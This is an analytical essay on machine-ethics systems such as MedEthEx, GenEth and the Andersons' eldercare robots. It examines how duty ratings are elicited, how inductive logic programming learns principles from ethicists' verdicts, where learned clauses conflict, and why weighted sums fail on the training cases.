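*Putting the Pieces Back Together* illustrates magnitude by comparing an act that injures 1,000 people with one that causes the same injury to 10. Concentration differs from magnitude because the number of people affected can change while the total stays the same. In Jeremy, an outing that makes one person very unhappy scores the same as one that makes two people somewhat unhappy, if the likelihoods are equal. Anyone who thinks it is worse to put the whole burden on one person would have to add a feature for that.

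Jones proposed his components to explain how people respond to moral issues at work, including whether they notice them, and some of the components don't measure how bad an act is. People may respond more strongly to an injury because it happens to a colleague or because everyone condemns it, but neither fact makes the injury more severe. A designer who included these components in a rating of harm would mix the amount of harm with people's reactions to it.

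*Developing a roadmap for the moral programming of smart technology* (Wernaart, 2021) adapts the list for engineers who need to judge how much is at stake in a programming decision, and therefore who should make it. Wernaart found proximity the least useful component because a machine starts with no sense of nearness to anybody. He also widened temporal immediacy into urgency, because consequences in the distant future can be just as unethical as immediate ones.

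One of his examples is an online shopping assistant that recommends sound systems, one of which is better value but uses slightly more electricity. The environmental harm from one sale is tiny, but the harm from all sales of the product could be considerable, and he suggests that the decision might then no longer count as low-stakes. Neither estimate is wrong, so a rater has to know whether the action is one recommendation or the policy behind all of them, which an anchor for "some harm" doesn't specify.

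Wernaart also thinks moral intensity is almost by definition *perceived* intensity, because it depends on the person assessing it. He adds, citing earlier research, that personal differences matter less when the consequences are serious or society largely agrees. If this also holds for ratings of single features, people will disagree most about the milder harms and benefits. Those ratings matter in MedEthEx because, when a refusal is not fully autonomous, the advice can change if a rating moves from no harm to some harm, or from a small benefit to a large one.

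An undated table, *Moral Intensity Dimension Ratings Across Clinical Vignettes*, shows what can go wrong when someone adds the six components together. It rates twelve short medical cases from 1 to 5 on each component. Two of them have the same total:

| Component | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | 4 | 3 |
| Social consensus | 5 | 4 |
| Probability of effect | 3 | 4 |
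| Temporal immediacy | 3 | 3 |
| Proximity | 4 | 4 |
| Concentration of effect | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 22 |

Case 5 has larger consequences, but they are less likely and more spread out. A doctor deciding what to do would want to know this, but the total doesn't show it.

The table also converts each total into a percentage of the maximum of 30, so both cases come out at 73%. Since every component starts at 1, a case with the lowest rating on everything would still total 6, or 20%. The raters also use little of the scale. The twelve totals all lie between 20 and 28, and every case has a 3 or a 4 for temporal immediacy. The cases may really be that similar, but a five-level scale adds little to a two-level one if raters use only two of its levels.

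### Getting ratings by asking questions

When a health worker wants advice from MedEthEx, the program asks questions and derives the ratings from the answers, so the worker doesn't have to choose numbers from a scale. Anderson and colleagues built this part as a set of finite-state machines, one for each duty. A finite-state machine is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Most of the states in MedEthEx are questions, and each answer leads either to another question or to a final state, which is a rating or a request for more information. The order of the questions encodes the ethicists' knowledge of how to rate a duty.

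Case 1, in which a religious patient refuses an antibiotic, shows how such a sequence works. The questions below are reconstructed from the anchors and the team's three conditions for a fully autonomous decision, so the program's wording may differ.

| Duty | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | Is the patient likely to suffer harm that the antibiotic would prevent? | Yes | Next question |
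| | Would the harm be severe? | Yes, he would probably die | Try again +2, accept −2 |
| Beneficence | Is the antibiotic likely to improve his quality of life? | Yes | Next question |
| | Would the improvement be significant? | Yes | Try again +2, accept −2 |
| Respect for autonomy | Does he understand his condition and what refusing will probably lead to? | Yes | Next question |
| | Is he free of outside constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money? | Yes | Next question |
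| | Is he free of inner constraints, such as pain, irrational fear or values that will probably change? | Yes | Try again −1, accept +2 |

Seven answers produce six numbers: +2, +2 and −1 for trying again, and −2, −2 and +2 for accepting the refusal. The program applies its learned rule to these numbers and recommends accepting.

Breaking the rating into questions makes it easier to find out why two people disagree. If one health worker gets +2 for accepting and another gets +1, they can compare their answers and might find that they disagree about whether the patient understood the prognosis, which they couldn't tell from the scores alone.

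Answering the questions still takes judgement, and the last one in the table is particularly difficult. The team counted values that are likely to change over time as an inner constraint. A belief that the patient has held for decades passes this test. But if he had joined the religion a month ago, a health worker who expected the new belief to fade would answer no, and accepting his refusal would score +1 instead of +2. Under the rule, the worker should then try again instead of accepting the refusal, because severe harm is at stake and the refusal no longer counts as fully autonomous.

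### Getting ratings from a robot's perceptions

The team started with an advisor for a practical reason. A program that advises people can ask them for the information it needs, while a robot that acts by itself often has to do without it. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) compared several systems that reason about ethics. Their case studies either used very simple methods to gather the facts or relied on an "oracle", meaning someone supplied the facts in a suitable form. They described this fact-gathering stage as particularly under-explored. They also listed as an open problem how far the features need labels for severity and uncertainty.

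The Andersons' first robot relied partly on such an oracle. As Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe it, the robot was a small humanoid Nao that reminded patients to take their medicine. An overseer entered five facts about each medicine:

- the time to take it
- the most harm that could result from not taking it: none, some or considerable
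- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good to expect from taking it
- how many hours it would take for that good to be lost

The robot calculated from these facts how its duty ratings should rise or fall over time. Suppose that missing a medicine does considerable harm, rated 2, after four hours. If the rating rises steadily, it is 1 after two hours. The robot can therefore accept a delay early on and override it later. GenEth leaves the task of rating actions to a component outside the ethical principle.

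A later eldercare robot gets its ratings differently. It exists both in simulation and as a physical machine, according to *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018). *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains the steps. The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low, whether it is time for a medicine and whether the patient has refused it. A *decision tree*, a branching series of tests on these perceptions, then rates each of six possible actions on each of seven duties. A learning program built the tree from situations for which the project's ethicist had supplied the ratings.

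In one situation, a medicine is due, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The tree produces the ratings in the table below, where 1 means "some" and 2 means "much". The table leaves out two duties on which every action scores 0 and lists the actions in the order the robot's ethical principle ranks them.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
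|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for other tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient. Warning and notifying have the same ratings except on autonomy, which notifying violates more seriously. If the scale stopped at −1, the robot would have no ethical reason to warn the patient before reporting him.

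Every input is a yes or a no, so the degrees come entirely from the ethicist's examples and the tree built from them. None of the ten perceptions concerns what the medicine is for or what happens if the patient goes without it. The tree must therefore give the same harm rating to refusing a mild painkiller and refusing a heart drug. The overseer of the first robot could enter that difference directly. The battery is also recorded only as low or not low, so the duty to stay ready can't become gradually more pressing as the charge runs down.

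Some of the entries are also hard to interpret without the ethicist's reasons. Looking for other tasks counts as doing the patient some good, while warning a patient who has refused medicine counts against the duty to do good. There may be a good explanation, but it can't be inferred from the anchors "some" and "much", which are much less detailed than those in MedEthEx.

If the robot's perceptions are faulty, its ratings will be too. The original robot cannot detect a conflict between sensor reports that the battery is both low and fully charged. Liao and colleagues propose adding a reasoning stage before the ratings to handle such conflicts. In their example, a report that the battery is fully charged normally counts against a report that it is low, but not if the robot has information that the battery is abnormal. The robot has this information, so it concludes that the battery is low.

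Robots can also measure some features by simulation. Dennis and Fisher describe robots from the Bristol Robotics Lab that predict the outcome of each possible action and calculate, among other things, how close it would bring any humans to danger. This measure needs no verbal anchors and can vary continuously. The method works for physical safety, but Dennis and Fisher point out that it is not effective for establishing risks to human free will and autonomy. Respect for autonomy, which determines the choice between warning and notifying in the eldercare example, will probably still depend on human ratings.

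### When the verdict sets the degree

In these systems, the same ethicist often supplies both the ratings and the verdict. An ethicist already convinced that a doctor should try again may unintentionally rate the benefit of treatment higher than they otherwise would. The ratings then appear to be independent support for the verdict, even though the verdict influenced them.

The order in which a program asks for information may help. MedEthEx's training program asks for the ratings of both actions first and then for the right action, but GenEth uses the verdict while it is collecting ratings. It rejects a case unless the right action does better than the wrong one on at least one duty. When two cases conflict, it asks the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a range. An ethicist who is sure of both verdicts therefore has to distinguish the cases by a new feature or a wider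 range.

In the medication example, the ethicist had good grounds for the difference because the case descriptions already distinguished a patient who would be slightly more comfortable from one whose debilitating symptoms would vanish. Anyone who read them without knowing the verdicts would call the second benefit larger. Before widening a range, the designer can therefore show both descriptions to someone who hasn't seen the verdicts and ask which involves more of the feature. If that person sees no difference, the new level probably records only the verdict.

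Mistakes in the other direction are harder to spot, because a rating can be wrong without causing a contradiction. Two driving cases in the GenEth paper illustrate this. In case 4, a driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle so close behind that it will hit the car. Leaving the driver in control scores −2 on preventing imminent harm to people. In case 6, a driver is about to hit a person on the road and hasn't begun to brake. Leaving that driver in control scores only −1, although case 4 had already extended the range to −2. It is hard to see why hitting a pedestrian should be the lesser harm, and the paper gives no anchors for this scale that might explain it.

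Taking control is right in both cases, and the learned principle recommends it whenever it scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm, so the problem does not show in either verdict. The problem appears when a pedestrian steps out, the driver fails to brake, and another vehicle is so close behind that it will hit the car if the car takes over and brakes hard. With the two ratings carried over, taking control scores −2 on preventing harm and leaving the driver in control scores −1. The principle would then leave the driver in control, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

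## Learning a decision rule from ethicists' verdicts

A verdict settles one case, but a program must also handle cases that nobody has judged. MedEthEx and GenEth learn a general rule from verdicts through *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples. The rule must be *complete* (it covers every positive example) and *consistent* (it covers no negative example). *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) still defines the technique by these two conditions.

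*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning legal rules from Italian court decisions, quotes the nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons, who called induction the inverse of deduction. Deduction infers a verdict from a rule and some facts, while induction infers a rule from verdicts. Usually more than one rule fits the same verdicts, and those rules can give different verdicts on the next case. What a program learns therefore depends on how it chooses among them as well as on the ethicists' verdicts.

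### From ratings to differentials

Each example compares two actions. For every duty, the program subtracts one action's rating from the other's to get the *differential*. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives an example with two duties, in which a patient refuses medicine and a robot must decide whether to notify an overseer.

| | Minimise harm | Respect autonomy |
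|---|---|---|
| Notify | +1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | +1 |
| Notify minus do not notify | +2 | −2 |

If notifying is right, the pair (+2, −2) is a *positive case*, in which the right action does better on harm by 2 and worse on autonomy by 2. Swapping the actions gives (−2, +2), a *negative case*, which the rule must not cover. One verdict from an ethicist therefore supplies two examples.

Subtraction discards some information. A choice between severe harm (−2) and some harm (−1) has the same differential as a choice between some harm and none, so the rule must treat them alike. This would be reasonable if the numbers formed an interval scale, but the anchors establish only their order.

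What the program learns from these cases is a *principle*, a list of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a minimum differential for every duty:

A is preferable to B if (Δ₁ ≥ v₁ and Δ₂ ≥ v₂ and …) or (Δ₁ ≥ w₁ and Δ₂ ≥ w₂ and …) or …

Here Δ₁ is A's rating on duty 1 minus B's, and v₁ and w₁ are the minimums that two different clauses set for that duty. A has to meet every minimum in at least one clause. A minimum of −1 lets A be worse than B by up to 1 on that duty. If a minimum is the lowest value the scale allows, the duty makes no difference to that clause.

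### The four clauses of MedEthEx

MedEthEx's ratings run from −2 to +2, so its differentials run from −4 to +4. Its four training cases give these positive cases:

| Case | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, religious patient | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2, false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3, cancer patient | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
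| 4, facial growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these and the four negative cases, the program learned one clause per training case. "Any" stands for a minimum of −4.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy | Meaning in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Any | Any | At least +3 | Accept a fully autonomous refusal |
| Low stakes | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 | Accept a refusal if no harm and at most a small benefit are at stake |
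| Harm | At least +1 | Any | At least −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake |
| Benefit | Any | At least +3 | At least −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a large benefit is at stake |

The program raises a minimum above −4 only to exclude a negative case. The benefit clause comes from case 4, with differentials of (0, +4, −2). The negative version of case 2, (0, +2, −2), differs from it only on beneficence, so the clause has to require more than +2 there. The negative version of case 1, (+4, +4, −3), has just as much benefit, so the clause also has to require more than −3 on autonomy. No negative case requires a higher minimum for nonmaleficence, so that minimum stays at −4.

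Together, these clauses form the rule that settles all 18 possible cases. The autonomy clause settles the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous. Of the other nine, the harm clause settles six, the low-stakes clause settles two, and the benefit clause settles one.

Anderson and colleagues thought this rule supported Ross, because it requires a difference of only +1 on nonmaleficence but +3 on beneficence. The support is limited because the program learned this asymmetry from the ethicists' verdicts, so it shows only that those ethicists agree with Ross. Comparing the two thresholds also assumes that a step of harm is comparable to a step of benefit.

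### How GenEth builds a principle

GenEth has to find its duties and their ranges while it learns. Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this on a car that can take over from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. In case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane because an object is ahead. In case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The table gives the positive differentials for all six cases. It uses one-word labels for the duties, which are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

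| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, moves into a clear lane | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, drifts between lanes | Take over | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, speeds to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4, hay bale, vehicle close behind | Take over | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5, greatly exceeds the limit | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
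| 6, about to hit a person | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The ethicist enters the cases one at a time. After each one, GenEth goes back to the most general rule, which covers every pair of actions in both directions, and makes it stricter:

1. Case 1 brings in collision, lane and autonomy, each rated from −1 to +1, so the differentials run from −2 to +2. The program begins with a minimum of −2 for all three. The negative case has −2 on autonomy, so raising that minimum to −1 keeps it out. The whole principle is now "autonomy at least −1".
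2. Case 2 needs more. To keep out both negative cases, the program raises the minimums for lane and autonomy to −1, but this loses the positive version of case 2, which has −2 on autonomy. The program therefore adds a second clause, again starting from the lowest minimums, and raises them until no negative case fits. The principle becomes "lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1, or lane at least +1".
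3. Case 3 brings in speed and harm, also rated from −1 to +1. The principle already covers the positive case and excludes the negative one, so it doesn't change.
4. Case 4 widens the ranges for collision and harm from −1 to +1 to −2 to +2, and their differentials can now run from −4 to +4. The old principle is wrong about this case in both directions. The program adds "harm at least −3" to the clause about lane and autonomy, and it adds a third clause, "collision at least +1".

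At the third step, the principle gives the right answer for a questionable reason. It leaves control with the driver, who is speeding to hospital, because doing so respects the driver's autonomy. The passenger's need does not affect the decision. The program does not search for a better explanation as long as the verdict is right.

In the fourth step, taking over is better by 4 on preventing harm to people and by only 1 on preventing collisions. Either difference would have separated the positive case from all the negative ones, but the program, strangely, used the difference on collisions. An ethicist would presumably have said that harm to people mattered more, but GenEth records only which action is right and how both actions rate on each duty, not which duty decided the verdict.

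The earlier cases did not require the wider ranges either. Under the old limits, both actions in case 4 could have scored −1 on collision, and the harm ratings would have been +1 and −1. The differentials would then match those of case 6, and no verdict would contradict them. The ethicist widened the ranges because the situation seemed to warrant it. GenEth allows widening for this reason as well as to resolve a contradiction.

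Case 5 extends the range for speed in the same way. From all six cases, GenEth produced a principle with five clauses:

| Clause | What the preferable action needs | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | Lane at least +1 | 2 |
| Collision | Collision at least +1 | 4 |
| Harm | Harm at least +1 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| Speed | Speed at least +1 and harm at least −1 | 5 |
| General | Lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1 | 1 |

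(The paper's text matches case 1 to the speed clause and case 5 to the general one, but the differentials fit only the other way round.)

The principle is complete and consistent for its six cases, but other principles would also be. A shorter one is possible because the harm clause also covers case 4, which makes the collision clause unnecessary. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that other sets of clauses would also have covered the positive cases in MedEthEx, where their program tended to restrict as few duties as possible.

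### When each action is preferable to the other

Suppose a driver swerves across the line to avoid a child in the road. The car could take over and steer back into the lane, where it would hit the child. None of the six cases is like this, but GenEth's scales can describe it:

| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Leave control | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
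| Take over minus leave control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

Taking over is better on the lane duty by 2. The lane clause requires only +1 and sets no limit on any other duty, so taking over is preferable. With the actions swapped, leaving the driver in control is better on the harm duty by 4. The harm clause requires only +1, so leaving the driver in control is also preferable.

Under Liao and colleagues' definition, when two clauses favour opposite actions, neither action is preferable and the principle provides no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. This definition stops the program from returning the verdict that it should hit the child, but it still treats the two actions as equally good, which no ethicist would accept.

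Such conflicts are common under this principle. Taking over always scores 2 lower on autonomy in these cases, and the other four differentials can combine in 9 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 ways. The principle favours only taking over in 515 of these combinations and only leaving control with the driver in 555. In the remaining 2,575, or 71%, it ranks each action above the other. Many of the combinations may never occur on a road, but six cases leave most of them undecided.

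This also undermines Anderson and Anderson's claim in the GenEth paper that a principle is a transitive relation that sorts actions into groups of equal preference. Suppose three actions differ only on autonomy and are rated +1, 0 and −1. The general clause allows a loss of 1, so the middle action ties with each of the others. These ties would put all three actions in one group, but the action at +1 is preferred to the one at −1.

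The eldercare robot's principle, which has ten clauses over seven duties, contains a conflict of its own. Liao and colleagues rate the robot's possible actions when the patient has refused medicine and the battery is low. Charging scores +2 on staying ready for work and −1 on doing good. Looking for other tasks scores −1 and +1, and the two actions are equal on the other five duties. Charging is preferable under one clause because it is ahead by 3 on readiness and behind by no more than 2 on doing good. Looking for tasks is preferable under another because it is ahead by at least 1 on doing good and behind by no more than 3 on readiness. Liao and colleagues miss this conflict because they carry over the preferences from the situation with a full battery, where looking for tasks wins outright. The conflict doesn't affect the robot's choice here, since warning the patient ranks above both actions.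 But if charging and looking for tasks were the best two options left, the robot would have no principled way to choose.

### Why the conflicts arise, and how more cases remove them

GenEth starts with a clause that covers every case and restricts it only until it excludes the known negative cases. In the six driving cases, staying in lane never competes with preventing harm, so no negative case led the program to add a condition about harm to the lane clause.

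Anderson and colleagues knew that their learner did this. Some of what a clause covers is common sense. If an action is right in a known case, an action that compares at least as well on every duty should be right too. The clauses also cover actions that compare less well than those in the training cases, which the team called "somewhat speculative". They were willing to assume that such untested cases are positive until they found a negative one, and then to change the clause. This follows Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people move back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, revising either when they clash.

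A more careful learner could keep only the common-sense part. It would prefer an action to its alternative only if the action compared at least as well, on every duty, as the right action did in one of the six cases. Such a rule never prefers both actions in the driving example, but it yields no preference in the case of the swerving driver. That may be acceptable for an advisor, because the health worker can decide, but a car has to do something.

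MedEthEx's principle has the same weakness, though it does not show up in the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. If one action prevented more harm and the other brought a much larger benefit, the first would be preferable under the harm clause and the second under the benefit clause. This cannot happen when a patient refuses treatment, because harm and benefit both count in favour of trying again. It could happen if someone applied the principle to a different dilemma, which the team planned to try.

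Suppose the ethicist now enters the swerving driver as case 7, with leaving control as the right action. The lane clause has to change because it covers the new negative case, (0, +2, −2, 0, −4). It must still cover case 2, (0, +2, −2, 0, 0), which differs only on harm. The program therefore raises the clause's minimum for harm from −4 to −3, just enough to exclude the new case. The clause is now "lane at least +1 and harm at least −3".

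The car no longer hits the child, but the conflict returns if the swerve avoids a lesser injury and the harm differential is −3 or −2. A less dramatic case would have taught the program more. If the ethicist judges that even a harm differential of −1 outweighs staying in lane, the program has to raise the minimum to 0, and the lane and harm clauses can no longer conflict. If ethicists supply only vivid cases with obvious answers, many intermediate cases will remain unsettled.

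It is possible to find these conflicts without waiting for an accident. Suppose one clause requires a differential of at least *u* on some duty, and another clause requires at least *v* on the same duty with the actions swapped. Both can hold only if the differential lies between *u* and −*v*, so *u* + *v* must be zero or less. Two clauses can conflict exactly when this is true for every duty. Here are the sums for the original lane and harm clauses:

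| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane clause | −4 | +1 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Harm clause | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | +1 |
| Sum | −8 | −1 | −4 | −8 | −3 |

Every sum is negative, so the clauses can conflict. If the lane clause's minimum for harm were raised to 0, the last sum would be +1 and the clauses couldn't conflict. GenEth already suggests kinds of cases that might refine a principle, and with this check it could suggest conflicting cases directly. The general clause also conflicts with itself, since each of its minimums is negative. Some of those conflicts are harmless ties between equally good actions, but the others need an ethicist's verdict.

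### The reasons for choosing this method

The Andersons used inductive logic programming because they didn't know in advance how the duties relate to each other, for example whether they form an order. They also argued that a fixed linear weight for each duty cannot capture the relationship. Clauses don't fix this relationship in advance, because a duty can be decisive in one clause and irrelevant in another.

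Examples are also scarce, since the method can use only cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson considered statistical methods a poor fit for so little data. They also objected that support vector machines, a statistical method that can handle complicated boundaries between classes, provide almost no explanation of their decisions. Researchers can extract rules from such a model afterwards, but they may overlap or leave gaps, or the extraction may use up cases that the ethicists worked hard to agree on.

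They gave a less convincing reason for rejecting decision trees. They report that a tree built from the driving cases yields a rule that is harder to read and covers fewer cases outside the training set. But covering more cases is an advantage only if the rule is right about them, and much of the GenEth principle's coverage consists of cases in which it ranks each action above the other.

The strongest reason is that people can trace a decision. If the car takes over from a drifting driver, they can trace that choice to the lane clause, and from there to case 2 and the ethicist's verdict. Dennis and Fisher similarly say that GenEth can report how the two options compared on each feature and which part of the principle decided between them. Tracing is useful even when the decision is wrong. An engineer investigating why the car steered towards the child would find that the lane clause rests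 on a single case in which nobody was in danger, and would know what kind of case to add.

Readers can still miss a problem in a readable principle. Anderson and Anderson put the driving principle into ordinary language: staying in one's lane is important, collisions and harm to people should be avoided, and speeding should be prevented unless it may be an attempt to save a life. This version sounds sensible partly because "important" leaves room for exceptions, but the lane clause in the principle itself allows none. Longer principles are also harder to take in, and the eldercare robot's has ten clauses containing 70 minimums.

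### Verdicts that contradict each other

The method requires someone to remove every inconsistency in the verdicts before the program can learn. No rule can fit opposite verdicts on cases with the same ratings, so a single careless verdict among a hundred good ones can prevent the program from learning any principle.

Two cases can also contradict each other when their ratings differ. A principle uses only differentials, so it treats a choice between severe and some harm the same as a choice between some harm and none, if everything else is equal. If ethicists favor autonomy in one case but not the other, they have to change a rating or add a feature, even though both verdicts may be reasonable.

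Anderson and Anderson concluded that it would be unwise to let an autonomous system operate in a domain where ethicists have no consensus. This limit is defensible for a care robot, but it means the method is of little use for the questions on which people most want help.

Newer learners can handle some inconsistency. ILASP, a program for learning logical rules, can assign a penalty to each example, which is incurred if the learned rules leave that example unexplained. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses these penalties to learn from unreliable examples. ILASP can also learn from examples that specify only which of two outcomes is better, much like the Andersons' cases, and *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses such examples to produce readable rules about preferences.

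Penalties would suit panels of ethicists. Discarding a unanimous verdict could carry a high penalty and discarding a three-to-two verdict a low one, so the learner would discard the disputed verdict first. Anderson and Anderson suggested something similar when they considered giving each clause a degree of certainty based on the size of the majority behind it. However, the learner may discard a correct verdict. If the patient in the odd case had a feature that nobody recorded, GenEth would stop and prompt for it, while a learner with penalties could treat the verdict as noise and continue.

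Dovier and colleagues use ILASP to learn rules from judges' past verdicts. They mark every learned rule so that a user can distinguish it from the articles of the criminal code, because earlier judgements in Italy can guide a court but don't become part of the code. A similar mark in an ethical advisor could show which clauses ethicists have approved and which the program inferred.

Their program also handles uncertain degrees differently from GenEth. How closely a stolen object was attached to the victim's body helps to distinguish snatch theft from robbery, but there is no objective way to measure it. The program works out the outcome for every level instead of asking for one number. New evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, then rules some levels out. An ethicist who can't decide whether a harm is 1 or 2 could learn in the same way whether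 the choice affects the verdict.

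## Whether degrees can be weighted and added

MedEthEx and GenEth never add up an action's ratings on different duties. An earlier program by the same team did. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe W.D., a system from 2004 that carries Ross's initials. The user rates how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and W.D. picks the action with the highest weighted sum. With the three duties of MedEthEx, an action's total would be

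*n* × nonmaleficence + *b* × beneficence + *a* × autonomy

where *n*, *b* and *a* are the weights of the duties. Every action gets a single total, so a program that works this way can always rank the actions. It also can't prefer each of two actions to the other, as GenEth's driving principle often does.

The simplest version gives every duty the same weight. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) uses this version to explain how EthEl, an eldercare robot designed by the Andersons, decides whether to remind a patient about her medicine. While the pill can safely wait, reminding her scores 0, 0 and −1 on the three duties, a total of −1. Leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and 2, a total of 2, so the robot waits. Once her health is at serious risk, reminding her scores 2, 2 and −1, a total of 3, and the robot reminds her.

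Plain addition does badly on MedEthEx's four training cases:

| Case | Total for trying again | Total for accepting | Higher total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, religious patient | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 | Try again | Accept |
| 2, false rumours | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | Tie | Accept |
| 3, cancer patient | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | Try again | Try again |
| 4, facial growth | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | Try again | Try again |

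Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate, which would rule out the obvious repair of giving autonomy more weight. Anderson and Anderson say in the 2014 GenEth paper that the team proved this formally in 2006, but their 2006 article on MedEthEx gives the conclusion without the argument. Some later accounts missed the change of method, including *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), which still describes MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum. The proof is short and needs only the four cases.

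### Why no weights fit the four cases

A weighted sum reproduces a verdict only if the right action gets the higher total. Multiplying each differential by its weight turns the four verdicts into four requirements:

| Case | Right action | Requirement | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | −4*n* − 4*b* + 3*a* > 0 | 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*) |
| 2 | Accept | −2*b* + 2*a* > 0 | *a* > *b* |
| 3 | Try again | 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0 | *n* + *b* > *a* |
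| 4 | Try again | 4*b* − 2*a* > 0 | 2*b* > *a* |

No three numbers meet all four requirements:

1. Case 3 implies that 4(*n* + *b*) is greater than 4*a*. Case 1 puts 3*a* above 4(*n* + *b*), so 3*a* is greater than 4*a*. This is possible only if *a* is negative.
2. By case 2, *b* is less than *a*, so 2*b* is less than 2*a*.
3. Because *a* is negative, 2*a* is less than *a*. It follows that 2*b* is less than *a*, but case 4 requires 2*b* to be greater than *a*.

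Adding the differentials of case 1 twice, case 2 twice, case 3 four times and case 4 once gives zero on every duty, so no set of weights can make the right action score higher in all four cases.

A negative weight for autonomy would be absurd anyway, since it would count respect for a patient's wishes against an action. If weights have to be positive, cases 1 and 3 are enough to rule out a weighted sum. Trying again leads accepting by 2 on both harm and benefit in case 3, and by 4 on both in case 1. Accepting leads on autonomy by 2 in case 3 and by 3 in case 1. If harm and benefit together outweigh autonomy in case 3, they must outweigh it by more in case 1, yet the ethicists' verdict in case 1 is to accept.

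### Changing the spacing of the scale

The proof depends on that small increase from 2 to 3, which comes from the numbers the team chose for autonomy: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a doubtful refusal and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. Any other increasing numbers would fit the anchors just as well.

Suppose that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +6 instead of +2, and everything else stays the same. Weights of *n* = 21, *b* = 11 and *a* = 20 now reproduce all 18 verdicts. On autonomy, accepting is ahead by 2 × 20 = 40 if the refusal is doubtful and by 7 × 20 = 140 if it is fully autonomous. Trying again is ahead on harm and benefit by these amounts:

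| | No benefit at stake | Small benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | 0 | 22 | 44 |
| Some harm | 42 | 64 | 86 |
| Severe harm | 84 | 106 | 128 |

If the refusal is doubtful, trying again wins when the entry is above 40, which is true in every case except those with no harm and at most a small benefit. If the refusal is fully autonomous, accepting always wins, because even the largest entry, 128, is less than 140. This is exactly MedEthEx's four-clause rule.

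If the harm and benefit scales stay as they are, any value above +5 would work as well as +6, given suitable weights. The autonomy scale does have to change, however a designer spaces harm and benefit. Either some harm or a large benefit is enough to outweigh a doubtful refusal, so severe harm and a large benefit together must count for more than twice as much as that refusal. A fully autonomous refusal has to outweigh even that combination, so its lead on the autonomy scale must be more than double the lead of a doubtful one. On the team's scale the leads are 3 and 2, which doesn't meet this condition.

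The original proof therefore shows that a weighted sum of these particular numbers fails. The failure comes as much from their even spacing as from the addition, so the proof doesn't show that the duties themselves can't be added.

The +6 is reverse-engineered from the verdicts, but +2 has no better justification than being the next whole number. A more serious worry is that +6 reflects a conviction about weight, when the rating is supposed to measure degree. A weighted sum can't separate the two, since only their product affects the total. Autonomy ratings of −1, +1 and +6 with a weight of 20 give the same results as ratings of −2, +2 and +12 with a weight of 10. Anderson and Anderson say that when ethicists disagree, GenEth reveals whether they differ about the features, their degrees or their relative weights. Verdicts alone can't reveal this, so somebody has to ask about the degrees separately,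 using anchors that don't mention what the doctor should do.

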